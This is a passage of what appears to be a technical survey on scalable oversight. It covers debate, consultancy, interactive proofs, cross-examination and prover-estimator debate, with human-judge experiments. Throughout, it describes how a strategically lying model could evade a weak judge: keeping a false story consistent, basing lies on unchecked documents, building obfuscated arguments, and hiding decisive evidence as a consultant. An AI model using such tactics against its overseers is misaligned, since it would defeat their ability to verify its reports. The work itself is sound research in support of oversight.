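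The threshold of one quarter comes from how much the true answers for different invoices can differ. For a fixed list of questions, each invoice has its own string of true answers. If two strings differ in only a few places, the answerer can lie in half of those places and leave both invoices equally plausible. To prevent this, every two strings must differ in more than twice as many places as there are lies. In a large set of yes-no strings, some pair differs in at most about half its places, so lies must make up less than a quarter of the answers.

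The share of lies a judge can tolerate also depends on the kind of question. If the judge may ask about only one binary digit at a time, the answerer can use all its lies on a single digit. In a long exchange about 1,024 invoices, Dhagat and colleagues' formula then puts the tolerable share at only about one in eleven, instead of one in three. They suggest that questions combining several digits are better than questions about single digits.

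These limits suit a noisy line, which corrupts messages regardless of their content, but a model that lies strategically has no reason to respect them. Dhagat and colleagues note that an adversary who may lie without limit is sure to defeat the search. If the bad invoice is 417, the answerer can answer as if it were 902. Half the answers about the ten digits will then be false, but none will contradict another, and repeating the questions will produce the same lies.

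A good record doesn't establish a limit either, since a model may lie only on the questions that matter. The strategies are better suited to honest mistakes, provided the mistakes stay within the limit. A model that misreads a smudged invoice may misread it every time it is asked, and those repeated errors could exceed the limit.

### One check, and who chooses it

A judge who can check part of a claim doesn't need any limit on lies. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a speaker who always wants the listener to accept a request. Whether the request is justified depends on two values that the speaker knows, and the listener can check only one. One example is an employer who has time to interview only one of an applicant's two previous employers. Another is a decision maker whose consultant favours a project whatever its merits. Glazer and Rubinstein look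 for the rule that makes the listener wrong least often, given that the speaker will exploit it.

In their first example, each value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, independently of the other, and the request is justified if they sum to at least 1. Suppose the listener ignores the speaker and always checks the first value, *x*. The request is then justified with probability *x*, so the listener should accept if *x* is at least 1/2. The chance of a mistake is 1 − *x* after an acceptance and *x* after a rejection. This chance rises from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, so its average is 1/4.

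Now let the speaker choose which value to show, and accept if it is at least some threshold *z*, where *z* is 1/2 or more. The listener can be wrong in two ways:

- The request is justified, but both values are below *z*. On a square with one value along each side, these cases form a right triangle with two sides of length 2*z* − 1, whose area is (2*z* − 1)²/2.
- The request is unjustified, but one value is at least *z*. These cases form two triangles, each with two sides of length 1 − *z*, whose total area is (1 − *z*)².

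The total error is therefore

E(*z*) = (2*z* − 1)²/2 + (1 − *z*)².

The error has slope 6*z* − 4, so it is smallest at *z* = 2/3, where it equals 1/18 + 1/9 = 1/6. Letting an interested speaker choose the evidence cuts the error by a third, but only if the listener raises the threshold from 1/2 to 2/3, because the speaker will show the better value. With the old threshold, the error is still 1/4.

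No other rule does better in this example, including rules that use chance. The proof relies on what Glazer and Rubinstein call the L-principle, which is easiest to see with the job applicant. Suppose the employer wants to hire only people who did well in both previous jobs, and there are three possible applicants. One did well in both jobs, one only in the first, and one only in the second. The other two can copy whatever the best applicant says. If the employer then checks the first job, the best applicant looks the same as the one who did well only there, so the employer will be wrong about one of them. If the employer checks the second job, the best applicant looks the same as the one who did well only in that job, and the employer will again be wrong about one of them. The chances of a mistake about the three applicants must therefore add up to at least 1.

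When a claim is true only if every part is good, the speaker shouldn't choose which part is checked. Suppose a report covers two invoices, each with a 90 per cent chance of being good, and is correct only if both are good. The judge can check only one. If the model chooses, it will show a good invoice whenever there is one, so the judge wrongly accepts in the 18 per cent of cases where exactly one is bad. If the judge picks at random, the error falls to 9 per cent, and by the L-principle no rule can do better. With 1,024 invoices, a check chosen by the model is almost useless. In the first example, by contrast, a high value counts towards the total and can make up for a low one.

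Some claims are better tested by a random check after the speaker has committed to an answer. In one of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, a lawyer argues that two testimonies contradict each other, and the court can investigate only one. They model this as a claim that two values differ. The listener asks for both values and then checks one at random. If the values are equal, the speaker has to misstate at least one of them, and the listener catches this at least half the time. With ten possible values and all 100 pairs equally likely, this rule errs 5 per cent of the time, while the best rule without randomness errs 9 per cent of the time. For the claim that the two values are equal, no check helps in this setting, and the listener does best to always reject the claim.

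The listener can also let the speaker choose which items to present, then check one of them at random. Suppose a request is justified if at least two of three items are good, and all eight combinations of good and bad are equally likely. The speaker names two items and the listener checks one at random. Justified requests always pass, and a speaker with only one good item passes half the time. The listener therefore errs with probability 3/16, compared with 1/4 under the best rule that doesn't use chance. In oversight, a model could nominate its best evidence and the judge could check a randomly chosen piece of it.

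For problems with two values and finitely many possibilities, Glazer and Rubinstein prove that there is an optimal rule, and a best reply to it by the speaker, under which the listener gains nothing by abandoning the rule, even after hearing a persuasive claim. But their model assumes that the check never fails and that the listener knows how likely each combination of values is. A judge overseeing a stronger model may know neither how common bad reports are nor how often its own checks go wrong.

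### Keeping a record of answers

A judge that can't check an answer against the world can still check it against the answerer's other answers. In 1970, C. L. Hamblin proposed that each participant in a dialogue should have a commitment store, a public list of the statements they have made or conceded, whether or not they believe them. Asserting a statement adds it to the store, and saying "no commitment" removes it.

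Suppose the model says that order 88 covers invoice 417 and that the director approved the order on 3 March. Later, while explaining another invoice, it says that the director approved nothing before 10 March. The store now contains two statements that can't both be true, and the judge can ask the model to withdraw one.

The store also shows which loaded questions are fair. For example, the judge may ask "When did the director approve order 88?" once the model has said that she approved it.

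Withdrawals are harder to regulate. In one of Hamblin's systems, both participants can keep retracting commitments forever, so either can always escape a contradiction. But a ban on retraction would prevent an honest model from correcting a mistake. In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe study when a speaker may retract a commitment. A reasonable rule for oversight would allow withdrawals but keep a record of them, because a model that has withdrawn five statements about approvals has shown that it is unreliable on that subject.

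The questioner also has to get useful commitments into the store. Caminada, in *On the formalization Socratic dialogue*, sketches a formal account of dialogues in which sharp questions more or less force someone into commitments, often until they contradict themselves. His examples are the conversations of Socrates, critical interviews and the cross-examination of witnesses. A vague reply such as "the approvals follow the usual process" is hard to contradict, so the judge should ask for names, dates and order numbers.

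Contradictions are hard to track even in a short exchange. Fifty statements make 1,225 pairs, and some contradictions appear only when three or more statements are combined. A weak judge would probably need software or another model to search the stored statements, and could then check any contradiction the search found.

### Questioning an expert

*Examination dialogue* (Walton, 2006) applies this kind of questioning to arguments that rely on expert opinion. An examination dialogue aims to extract information and test its reliability, according to *The Devil is in the Framework* (Makuła, 2022). A lawyer questioning an expert witness is a typical case. Often the expert is absent, and a layperson has to question someone who quotes them.

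The argument under examination has a simple form: the source is an expert in a field, the source says that something in that field is true, and so it is true. Walton treats such arguments as presumptive, meaning that the listener accepts the conclusion provisionally and may drop it later. Six critical questions test how strong the argument is. Walton wrote them for human experts, but each has a counterpart in the invoice case:

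| Critical question | In the invoice case | What the judge can do besides asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| How credible is the source as an expert? | How well does the model match invoices? | Test it on invoices with known orders |
| Is the claim within the expert's field? | Are these invoices like the ones in the test? | Compare the two batches |
| What exactly did the expert say? | Did the model report that someone approved each order, or only that each order exists? | Reread the report |
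| Is the expert personally trustworthy? | Does the model gain from a false report? | Find out what its developers rewarded |
| Do other experts agree? | Does another model find the same matches? | Use one with different training |
| Does the opinion rest on evidence? | Which order matches invoice 417? | Open both documents |

Makuła uses these questions to settle a dispute about whether expert opinion is good evidence. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi argued that it is weak, citing research in which experts' opinions were only slightly more accurate than chance. Makuła replies that this is true but trivial, because Mizrahi counts only opinions with no known evidence or agreement among experts behind them. On Walton's account, an argument from expert opinion can be close to worthless or very strong, depending on the answers to the critical questions.

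That reply works only if the answers are true. If the model says that it is credible, trustworthy and careful with evidence, those claims are also cheap talk. The questions are useful against a liar to the extent that the judge can answer them without relying on the model's word, as in the last column of the table. Trustworthiness is the hardest to check, because a judge may learn what the developers rewarded without knowing what the model learned from those rewards.

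### A liar whose answers agree

A capable liar can pass any test of consistency. Hamblin drew partly on medieval question games called *obligationes*, which Uckelman formalizes in *Obligationes as Formal Dialogue Systems*. An opponent puts statements to a respondent, who must answer by set rules, and the aim is to establish that a proposition is consistent. In a common version, the respondent first accepts a statement that is usually false. The respondent must then grant whatever follows from it and the earlier answers, deny whatever conflicts with them, and answer truthfully about everything else.

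If the first statement isn't self-contradictory, a respondent who reasons perfectly never has to contradict it or any later answer. If all the answers so far could be true together, there is a possible situation in which they are all true, and the next statement is either true or false in that situation. So at least one reply, granting the statement or denying it, is consistent with all the earlier answers. The same argument applies to every later question.

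Even more simply, a lying model can make up one complete false file, in which order 88 matches invoice 417, and answer every question from it. Its answers will be as consistent with one another as an honest model's.

Less capable liars may not manage this. Glazer and Rubinstein, in *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents*, study a listener who announces in advance the conditions that a persuasive story must meet, and a speaker with a limited ability to find a false story that meets them. But the judge most needs protection from a strong model, which is more likely to find such a story. A human liar may also forget what they said earlier, while a model can usually reread the whole exchange before it answers. Questioning an isolated copy that can't see the exchange removes that advantage, but it doesn't expose a false story that both copies would make up in the same way.

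Commitments still help if the judge can make a few checks. To keep a false story consistent, the model may have to add false details about suppliers, amounts and dates, and the judge can check some of them. Suppose the store contains 50 statements that could be checked, and the judge has time to check five, chosen at random. If one of the 50 is false, the judge has a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If questioning has forced the model to make ten false statements among the 50, the chance of finding at least one rises to 69 per cent. The best follow-up questions are therefore those that a model telling a false story can answer only by contradicting a document the judge can open. A model that knows which documents the judge can open will try to base its story on the others.

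## What complexity theory proves about a limited judge

Complexity theorists study answerers that can lie any number of times without contradicting themselves. They model the judge as a computer program with limited running time and work out which claims it can still settle.

Here "little time" means polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. The results involve four classes of problem.

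| Class | What it contains | How a polynomial-time judge can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems a computer can solve in polynomial time | Alone |
| NP | Problems whose "yes" answers have a proof that takes polynomial time to check | By checking a proof from one answerer |
| PSPACE | Problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | By asking one answerer random questions, or by judging a debate |
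| NEXP | Problems whose "yes" answers have a proof that may be exponentially long | By questioning answerers that can't communicate |

### Random questions from the judge

If one of the 1,024 invoices is bad, a judge who checks 20 at random has about a 2 per cent chance of finding it, because one bad invoice affects only one entry in the list. Encoding the list can spread the error across many entries. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. Suppose the model writes 1 for each good invoice and 0 for each bad one, finds the polynomial of degree at most 1,023 that passes through all 1,024 values, and evaluates it at a million points. (Working with remainders after division by a large prime keeps the numbers small.) If one verdict changes, the old and new polynomials agree at no more than 1,023 of those points,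 so checking one of the million at random will distinguish the two lists about 99.9 per cent of the time.

The judge still needs to know the right value at that point, and working it out from the documents would mean checking every invoice. Interactive proofs avoid this by using further questions to make the answerer justify each value. The main tool is the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990.

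The formula "*x* or *y*" is a small example. It is true for three of the four combinations of truth values, but a lying answerer claims it is true for all four. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression *x* + *y* − *xy* equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so the dispute is over whether its four values sum to 3 or 4. The judge and the answerer do their arithmetic with remainders after division by 101.

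1. The judge asks for the sum over both values of *y*, written as a straight line in *x*. The right answer is *x* + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The liar needs them to add up to 4, so it sends a different line, such as 2*x* + 1.
2. The judge picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 37, and puts it in place of *x*. The liar's line gives 75, while the right value is 38.
3. The judge asks for the expression with *x* = 37, written as a line in *y*. The right answer is 37 − 36*y*, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 38. The liar has to reach 75, so it sends, for example, 37 + *y*.
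4. The judge picks another random number, say 58. The liar's line gives 95. The judge works out 37 + 58 − 37 × 58 itself and gets a remainder of 70, which exposes the lie.

The liar goes undetected only if one of the random numbers falls where the liar's false line crosses the true one. The chance is at most 1 in 101 per round, or about 2 per cent in total, and a larger prime makes it negligible. A formula with 30 variables has more than a billion combinations to add up, but the protocol needs only 30 rounds.

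Adi Shamir extended the method to the true-or-false games described earlier, which alternate "some" and "every". His proof replaces "every" with multiplication and "some" with a similar operation, and adds steps to keep the polynomials simple. It shows that IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that a judge can settle by asking one untrusted answerer random questions.

The judge must keep each random number secret until the liar has committed to a line, and can then announce it. If the liar had known in advance that the judge would choose 37, it could have sent a false line that gives the right value at 37. The judge needs no other secrets.

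Some interactive proofs seem to depend on secrecy. Suppose an answerer claims that two network diagrams are different, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. The judge secretly tosses a coin to choose a diagram, shuffles the names of its points, shows the result to the answerer and asks which diagram it came from. If the networks are the same, the answerer can only guess, and its chance of being right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. But if it could see the coin, it would be right every time, even though its claim is false.

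Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved in 1986 that every proof of this kind can be converted into one in which the judge's random choices are public. In the network example, renaming the originals can produce twice as many different diagrams if the two networks differ. So the judge announces a random rule that few diagrams satisfy, and asks the answerer for a renaming of either original that satisfies it. The answerer succeeds more often when there are twice as many diagrams to choose from, so by repeating the test, the judge can tell the two cases apart. An overseer could likewise publish in advance its method for drawing questions, though not the draws themselves.

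Random questions can also work on a written proof. According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the PCP theorem shows that any solution checkable in polynomial time can be encoded so that reading only three randomly chosen bits gives a meaningful test of it.

These results would be very useful for overseeing AI if they applied to human judgement, but the paper points out that both IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem fail when a computation consults a black box, such as a person's opinion. In step 4 of the sum-check, for example, the judge had to evaluate *x* + *y* − *xy* at 37 and 58, which are neither true nor false. The formula has a value there, but a person who can judge whether order 88 matches invoice 417 has no formula to evaluate at such numbers.

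### An opponent chooses where to look

An opponent can find the error without any encoding. Demirci and Say (2012), in *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness*, treat an interactive proof as a debate in which the opponent says nothing. If the opponent speaks, the judge no longer has to rely on random questions.

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. In a small version, a debater claims there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are 172. It has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. The right counts are 97 and 75, so if the debater's two numbers add up to 173, at least one is wrong. The opponent points to a wrong half, the debater splits that half again, and after ten splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add pairs of counts and check whether one number is prime. For numbers of up to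 100 binary digits, a hundred splits replace about 2¹⁰⁰ primality tests.

The same method works for any computation that uses a polynomial amount of memory. The debater states what the memory contains halfway through, and the opponent chooses the half that contains a mistake. After *n* rounds, they have narrowed a computation of 2ⁿ steps to one step, so debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. It can't settle problems outside PSPACE, because a computer can work through the possible debates branch by branch using only polynomial memory, as it can with the true-or-false games.

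A single answerer facing random questions also reaches PSPACE, so adding an opponent doesn't enlarge the class of problems the judge can decide. The opponent helps because the method still works when the computation consults a black box. The judge checks an ordinary step of the computation, and that step can be a question to the black box, such as "Does order 88 match invoice 417?"

### How little the judge has to read

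*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge can read, across the input and the transcript, and still always decide correctly. The honest debater must be able to win whatever the other debater does.

The main tool is error pointing. Suppose a circuit of *s* gates can solve a problem, and each gate turns two bits into one. (An "and" gate, for instance, gives 1 only if both inputs are 1.) The first debater claims that the circuit outputs 0 and writes down a value for every gate. The opponent names one gate, and the judge checks whether its value follows from its two inputs.

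Suppose the true output is 1. If the first debater lists the output gate as 1, it contradicts its own claim that the output is 0. Otherwise at least one gate has a wrong value. The first wrong value, counting forward from the inputs, belongs to a gate whose own inputs are right, so the value doesn't follow from them. The opponent can name that gate and win. If the output is 0, an honest first debater lists every gate correctly, and any gate the opponent names will pass the check.

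The judge reads log₂ *s* bits to learn which of the *s* gates the opponent named, one bit for the gate's value and two for its inputs, for a total of log₂ *s* + 3. That is 13 bits for 1,024 gates and 23 bits for about a million.

The invoice report needs even fewer bits. If the model has listed an order for each invoice and each comparison counts as one bit, the opponent names invoice 417 in ten bits and the judge looks up one verdict, for a total of 11. Ten bits wouldn't be enough, because a judge that reads ten bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, could look in at most 1,023 places across all possible sequences of answers. At least one of the 1,024 verdicts would therefore never affect its decision.

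The paper then applies error pointing to the judge's work. In an ordinary debate, a judge may have to read the whole transcript and reason about it in polynomial time. A circuit of polynomial size can do that reasoning, so the first debater can write out the value of each gate, and the opponent can point to a value that is wrong. The judge then reads a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the question.

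The converse also holds. If the judge reads only *a* log₂ *n* bits, where *a* is a constant, there are only about *n*ᵃ places it could ever look, so the debaters can shorten the debate to polynomial length. The problems that need only O(log *n*) bits are therefore exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length advice text that depends only on the question's length.

Making random choices barely reduces how many bits the judge must read. If the answer can depend on any of the *n* input bits, a judge who is allowed to be wrong a third of the time still has to read at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits, or seven when *n* is 1,024. The proof pairs questions that differ in one bit and have opposite answers, then constructs a transcript that fits both, so a judge who doesn't read that bit can't tell them apart.

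Demirci and Say report a theorem of Anne Condon and colleagues that a judge who makes a few random choices can settle any PSPACE problem by reading a constant number of bits of the debate. This is compatible with the result above because the theorem counts only bits of the debate, while the 2026 measure also counts bits of the input.

The number of bits a judge reads doesn't measure how long judging takes. Reading a gate's value takes a moment, while comparing an invoice with an order may take ten minutes. This count also excludes the debaters' work, and the theorems assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

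### Copies questioned apart

Halving a computation works only if the judge can read the contents of its memory. Barnes and colleagues consider a computation whose memory is too large to show, so that a dishonest debater can describe it only vaguely. In the first round, the opponent can still find out which half to attack. Exactly one midpoint follows from the start, and any midpoint that leads to the false ending must differ from it in some bit, so the opponent can ask about that bit. After another round, the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch may all be vague. Each description may then fit exponentially many exact states, and the opponent can't tell which half to attack.

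Cross-examination solves this problem in theory, because a copy of the debater from the beginning of the debate doesn't know which part of the computation is now in dispute. If the copy answers consistently, its answers define a complete table of the computation, though nobody could write it all down. Since the claimed result is false, the table contains a false step. The opponent is a copy of the same model, so it can predict the table's entries and steer the debate to that step, where only a few bits matter. If the debater gives different bits, the opponent shows the judge the copy's answer. If the copy answers unpredictably, the opponent can ask it the same question several times and show that the answers conflict.

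Cross-examination extends debate to NEXP. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund had already proved around 1990 that a judge can reach the same class without an honest opponent. In their multi-prover proofs, the judge asks random questions of two answerers that can't communicate and may both be lying.

Suppose the answerers falsely claim that a map with 1,024 borders needs only three colours, and their shared list gives the same colour to both sides of just one border. A judge who picks a border at random and asks each answerer about one side has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the fault. Multi-prover proofs use polynomial encodings to make such a fault show up far more often, while in cross-examination the opponent tells the judge which border to check.

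Hiding the opponent's moves from a single debater doesn't have the same effect. Demirci and Say cite John Reif's result that debates remain within PSPACE even if the opponent can send the judge private messages, provided the judge runs in polynomial time and makes no random choices. A single debater remembers everything it has seen, so the opponent might as well save its private messages until the end. Isolated copies are different because each can receive a question that the other doesn't know about.

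*Doubly-Efficient Debate* drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power, and uses isolated copies to reduce the judge's work. The debaters use error pointing on a computation that one of them has written out in full. An honest debater needs to run the computation only once and wins even if the liar has unlimited computing power. Developers can question an isolated copy by removing the earlier messages from the model's context.

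For a computation of *T* steps that sometimes consults human judgement, the judge's time is proportional to *l* log *T*, where *l* is the length of one question to a person. The number of such questions does not depend on *T*. Suppose a computation takes a million steps and uses 10,000 bits of memory. Without copies, repeatedly halving the computation to reach a single step takes about 20 rounds, and the judge reads about 200,000 bits of memory contents. With copies, the judge reads 20 bits to locate the step, plus whatever that step uses.

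### What the theorems assume about people

The cross-examination theorem treats human judgement as a fixed function, which always gives the same answer to the same question. A dishonest player can exploit mistakes it can predict, as in a semantic game. If the judge has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly rejecting each correct step, a correct argument of 1,024 steps has a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one step that an opponent could use to defeat it.

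*Doubly-Efficient Debate* partly allows for uncertain judgement. In one example, a model reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to exclude those with clear flaws. It states the probability that a person would call a study flawed, perhaps 3/4, rather than stating that the study is flawed. If the opponent disputes this probability, the judge asks many people and checks whether about 3/4 of them call the study flawed.

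The protocol needs opinions from O(*K*²) people, where *K* measures how much the final answer can shift when the probabilities shift slightly. This number doesn't depend on the length of the computation, but it can still be large. With *K* = 1, the formula in the published protocol calls for about 20 million opinions to settle one disputed step, though constants in such proofs are often far larger than necessary. The paper leaves open what happens when people are reliably wrong about certain questions.

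The theorem also requires an argument that people could check step by step if they had the time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* states this assumption explicitly. The invoice case meets the requirement because a list of matching orders is such an argument. An expert's opinion may have no such argument behind it. Barnes and Christiano argue in *Debate update* that experts are justifiably confident of far more than they could prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. An expert may trust a concept because it has worked in many cases, rather than because of an argument from simpler principles.

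Even when a full argument exists, it may be too long to write out. A debater could instead reveal only the parts that its opponent asks about, as in the halving method, but then the opponent has to know which parts to ask about.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano found that the trouble in the two-pipe debate was common in further debates between people about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

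Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Efficient tests show that it isn't prime, but no published method can find its factors in a feasible time. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which, because a method that could always tell would also factor the number. Splitting the ranges further leads to the same problem.

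The honest debater's argument consists of a test result and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater can reply that this proof must contain a mistake, although it can't find one. The judge then sees two long arguments, and each debater claims that the other's has a flaw but can't locate it. Almost any step the judge checks in either argument will be correct.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, since the honest debater could explain that checking a proof is much easier than finding a factor. They had more trouble with the physics problems. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every one they studied. The dishonest debater repeatedly picks a supporting claim that sounds reasonable and has about an even chance of being true if the debater's answer is wrong. Eventually the debater is either defending something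 true or has collected enough false premises to support almost anything.

Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two, expanding less than half of each, and each still had about 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. If an argument needs 100 independent steps and each is 99 per cent likely to be correct, the whole argument has a 37 per cent chance of being correct.

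Errors can also become harder to find as a debate proceeds. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, the debaters can count small collections exactly but can only estimate large ones. Suppose the dishonest debater overstates a large total by 8, and the debaters need ten halvings to reach a collection they can count. The dishonest debater puts half of the excess in each half, so that neither looks suspicious, and continues until the excess sits in eight of the 1,024 small collections. An opponent that has to guess at each halving has less than a 1 per cent chance of reaching one of those eight.

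The PSPACE and NEXP theorems don't cover these cases, because they assume that the honest debater can find any flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters can do only polynomial-time work, the judge can trust only answers to problems in a class called MA. For these problems, a single answerer could write out a complete proof for the judge to check using random choices. Doubly-efficient debate has the same limit, because a debater must still write out the whole argument even though the judge doesn't have to read all of it.

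### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and together, rather than find a false one. The prover then chooses a subclaim and marks its estimate as too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

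Suppose the prover supports a false claim with four subclaims, all of which would have to be true. Both models know that exactly one is false, but neither knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of 75 per cent, and gives the main claim a probability of zero. If the prover picks a subclaim and says that 75 per cent is too low, it gains 0.25 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.75 when it is false. Its average gain is

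0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.

Saying that the estimate is too high gives the same average. In an ordinary debate, the opponent would have to pick the false subclaim and would fail three times out of four. Here the prover has to find it.

The prover also earns a reward in each round if it correctly predicts how the estimator's new probabilities will conflict with the one it gave earlier. This reward grows each round. An estimator that wrongly doubts a true claim must either contradict itself later or disagree with the human judge at the end, and the loss then outweighs its earlier gains.

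Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can secure a certain minimum average reward, provided it can answer all its own subclaims and its argument is stable. If a prover is right only half the time, an estimator can limit its average reward to about half that minimum. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but not vastly more if each claim has only a few subclaims. The computing power it needs includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per claim. This factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

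An argument is stable if small errors about its subclaims can't have a large effect on its conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. For example, suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. Reversing the result takes errors in a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

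The invoice report is much less stable, because a single bad invoice makes it false. Splitting the batch into four parts, and each part into four again, takes the debaters to one of the 1,024 invoices after five rounds. For a correct report, ρ is 4 at each split. The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ⁵, which is 1,024 here, no better than choosing invoices at random. If each conclusion needed only three of its four supporting claims, and all four were true, ρ would be 2 and ρ⁵ would be 32.

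An earlier preprint defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error that Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed. The corrected version appeared in July 2026. Without stability, the protocol still prevents a dishonest prover from benefiting, but it may reject true claims whose only available arguments are fragile. The paper suggests requiring computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims, where every step matters, and reserving this kind of debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

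In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) describe independent evidence as one source of stability, but add that someone then has to establish that the evidence is independent. In a comment on their summary, Beth Barnes objects that the protocol doesn't solve the examples that first showed the problem. A judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was accepting honest arguments that are long and fragile, and the new protocol rejects many of those too.

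The guarantee also concerns average rewards during training, so a judge can't use it to determine which side is right in a particular debate. And it depends on the estimator having access to whatever the prover knows. Irving writes in the same discussion that this assumption is reasonable for two copies of one model, but that a much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

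## Experiments comparing debate with consultancy

Comparing judge accuracy in debate and consultancy is a rough test of whether an informed opponent helps the judge more than the judge's own questions do. It is rough because in some experiments the judge can also question the debaters, and in others the judge asks no questions.

### Stories the judge has not read

In the first experiments, in 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people argue about difficult reading questions for one or two turns. Kenton and colleagues report that these debates didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let each exchange run for as long as the judge wanted, and debate outperformed consultancy.

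Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debating team, took turns as experts and judges. The experts read a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters. The judge saw a question about it, two possible answers, and whatever the experts wrote or quoted. The researchers chose questions that most people had got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone with unlimited time had got right.

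A debater could write 750 characters per round, including up to 250 characters of confirmed quotation. A consultant had twice as much of each, so the limits per round were the same in both protocols. Judges could question the experts in either protocol. After each round they gave a probability for each answer, then either stopped or paid a small penalty to continue. A judge who put probability *p* on the correct answer after *t* extra rounds scored

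log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*.

A judge scored −1 for stopping immediately with 50 per cent on each answer. Finishing with 90 per cent on one answer after two extra rounds scored about −0.25 if that answer was right and −3.42 if it was wrong.

Judges chose the correct answer in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies, a difference that is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0. The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so consultancy judges would on average have scored better by answering "50 per cent" and stopping immediately. Consultants quoted more of the story per round than the two debaters combined, but judges had trouble because of which passages they saw. Dishonest consultants deceived judges 40 per cent of the time.

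When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it was bad at lying. When it was the consultant, judges were right 87 per cent of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74 per cent if it argued for the right one.

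In 2024, Khan and colleagues got better arguments out of models by having GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each turn and a second copy pick the one it rated most persuasive. Twenty-one people then judged the exchanges on 47 questions about similar stories. They were right 88 per cent of the time with debate, 78 per cent with consultancy and 60 per cent with no help. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, the figures were 76, 54 and 48 per cent.

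The same study varied how persuasive the models were, and the model judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive but less accurate as consultants did. Michael and colleagues' results are similar. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled human debaters and consultants raised accuracy in debates and lowered it in consultancies, although neither change was significant alone. If the pattern holds for stronger models, a judge's own questions will protect it less as the answerer improves. But Michael and colleagues warn that their dishonest debaters may not have found the best strategies, and they might have missed the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano describe.

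### What the judges failed to find out

Both teams read through the exchanges in which human judges had chosen wrongly and labelled the causes. One mistake could have several causes.

| Cause of the mistake | Michael and colleagues, consultancy | Michael and colleagues, debate | Khan and colleagues, consultancy | Khan and colleagues, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not draw key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | n/a | 74% | n/a |
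| Honest side used the evidence poorly | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument or key evidence | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |
| Honest side did not answer its opponent properly | 0% | 21% | n/a | 26% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% | Fixed number of rounds | Fixed number of rounds |

In consultancies, the most common problem was that the judge never obtained the decisive passage. Khan and colleagues add that when a judge asks for contrary evidence and gets none, the judge can't tell whether an honest consultant has none to give or a dishonest one is hiding it. In debates, the honest side usually had the decisive passage but failed to use it. Greater capability should help an honest debater avoid that mistake, but it should also help a dishonest consultant hide evidence.

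The percentages from Michael and colleagues rest on few cases, since their accuracy figures imply only about 25 mistakes in each protocol. In 25 per cent of debate mistakes, or about six debates, the judge stopped after one round. In one of these, the judge read the two opening statements, moved to 70 per cent for the wrong answer and ended the debate before the honest side could reply. In another 8 per cent of debate mistakes, the judge stopped immediately after changing sides. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round in both situations.

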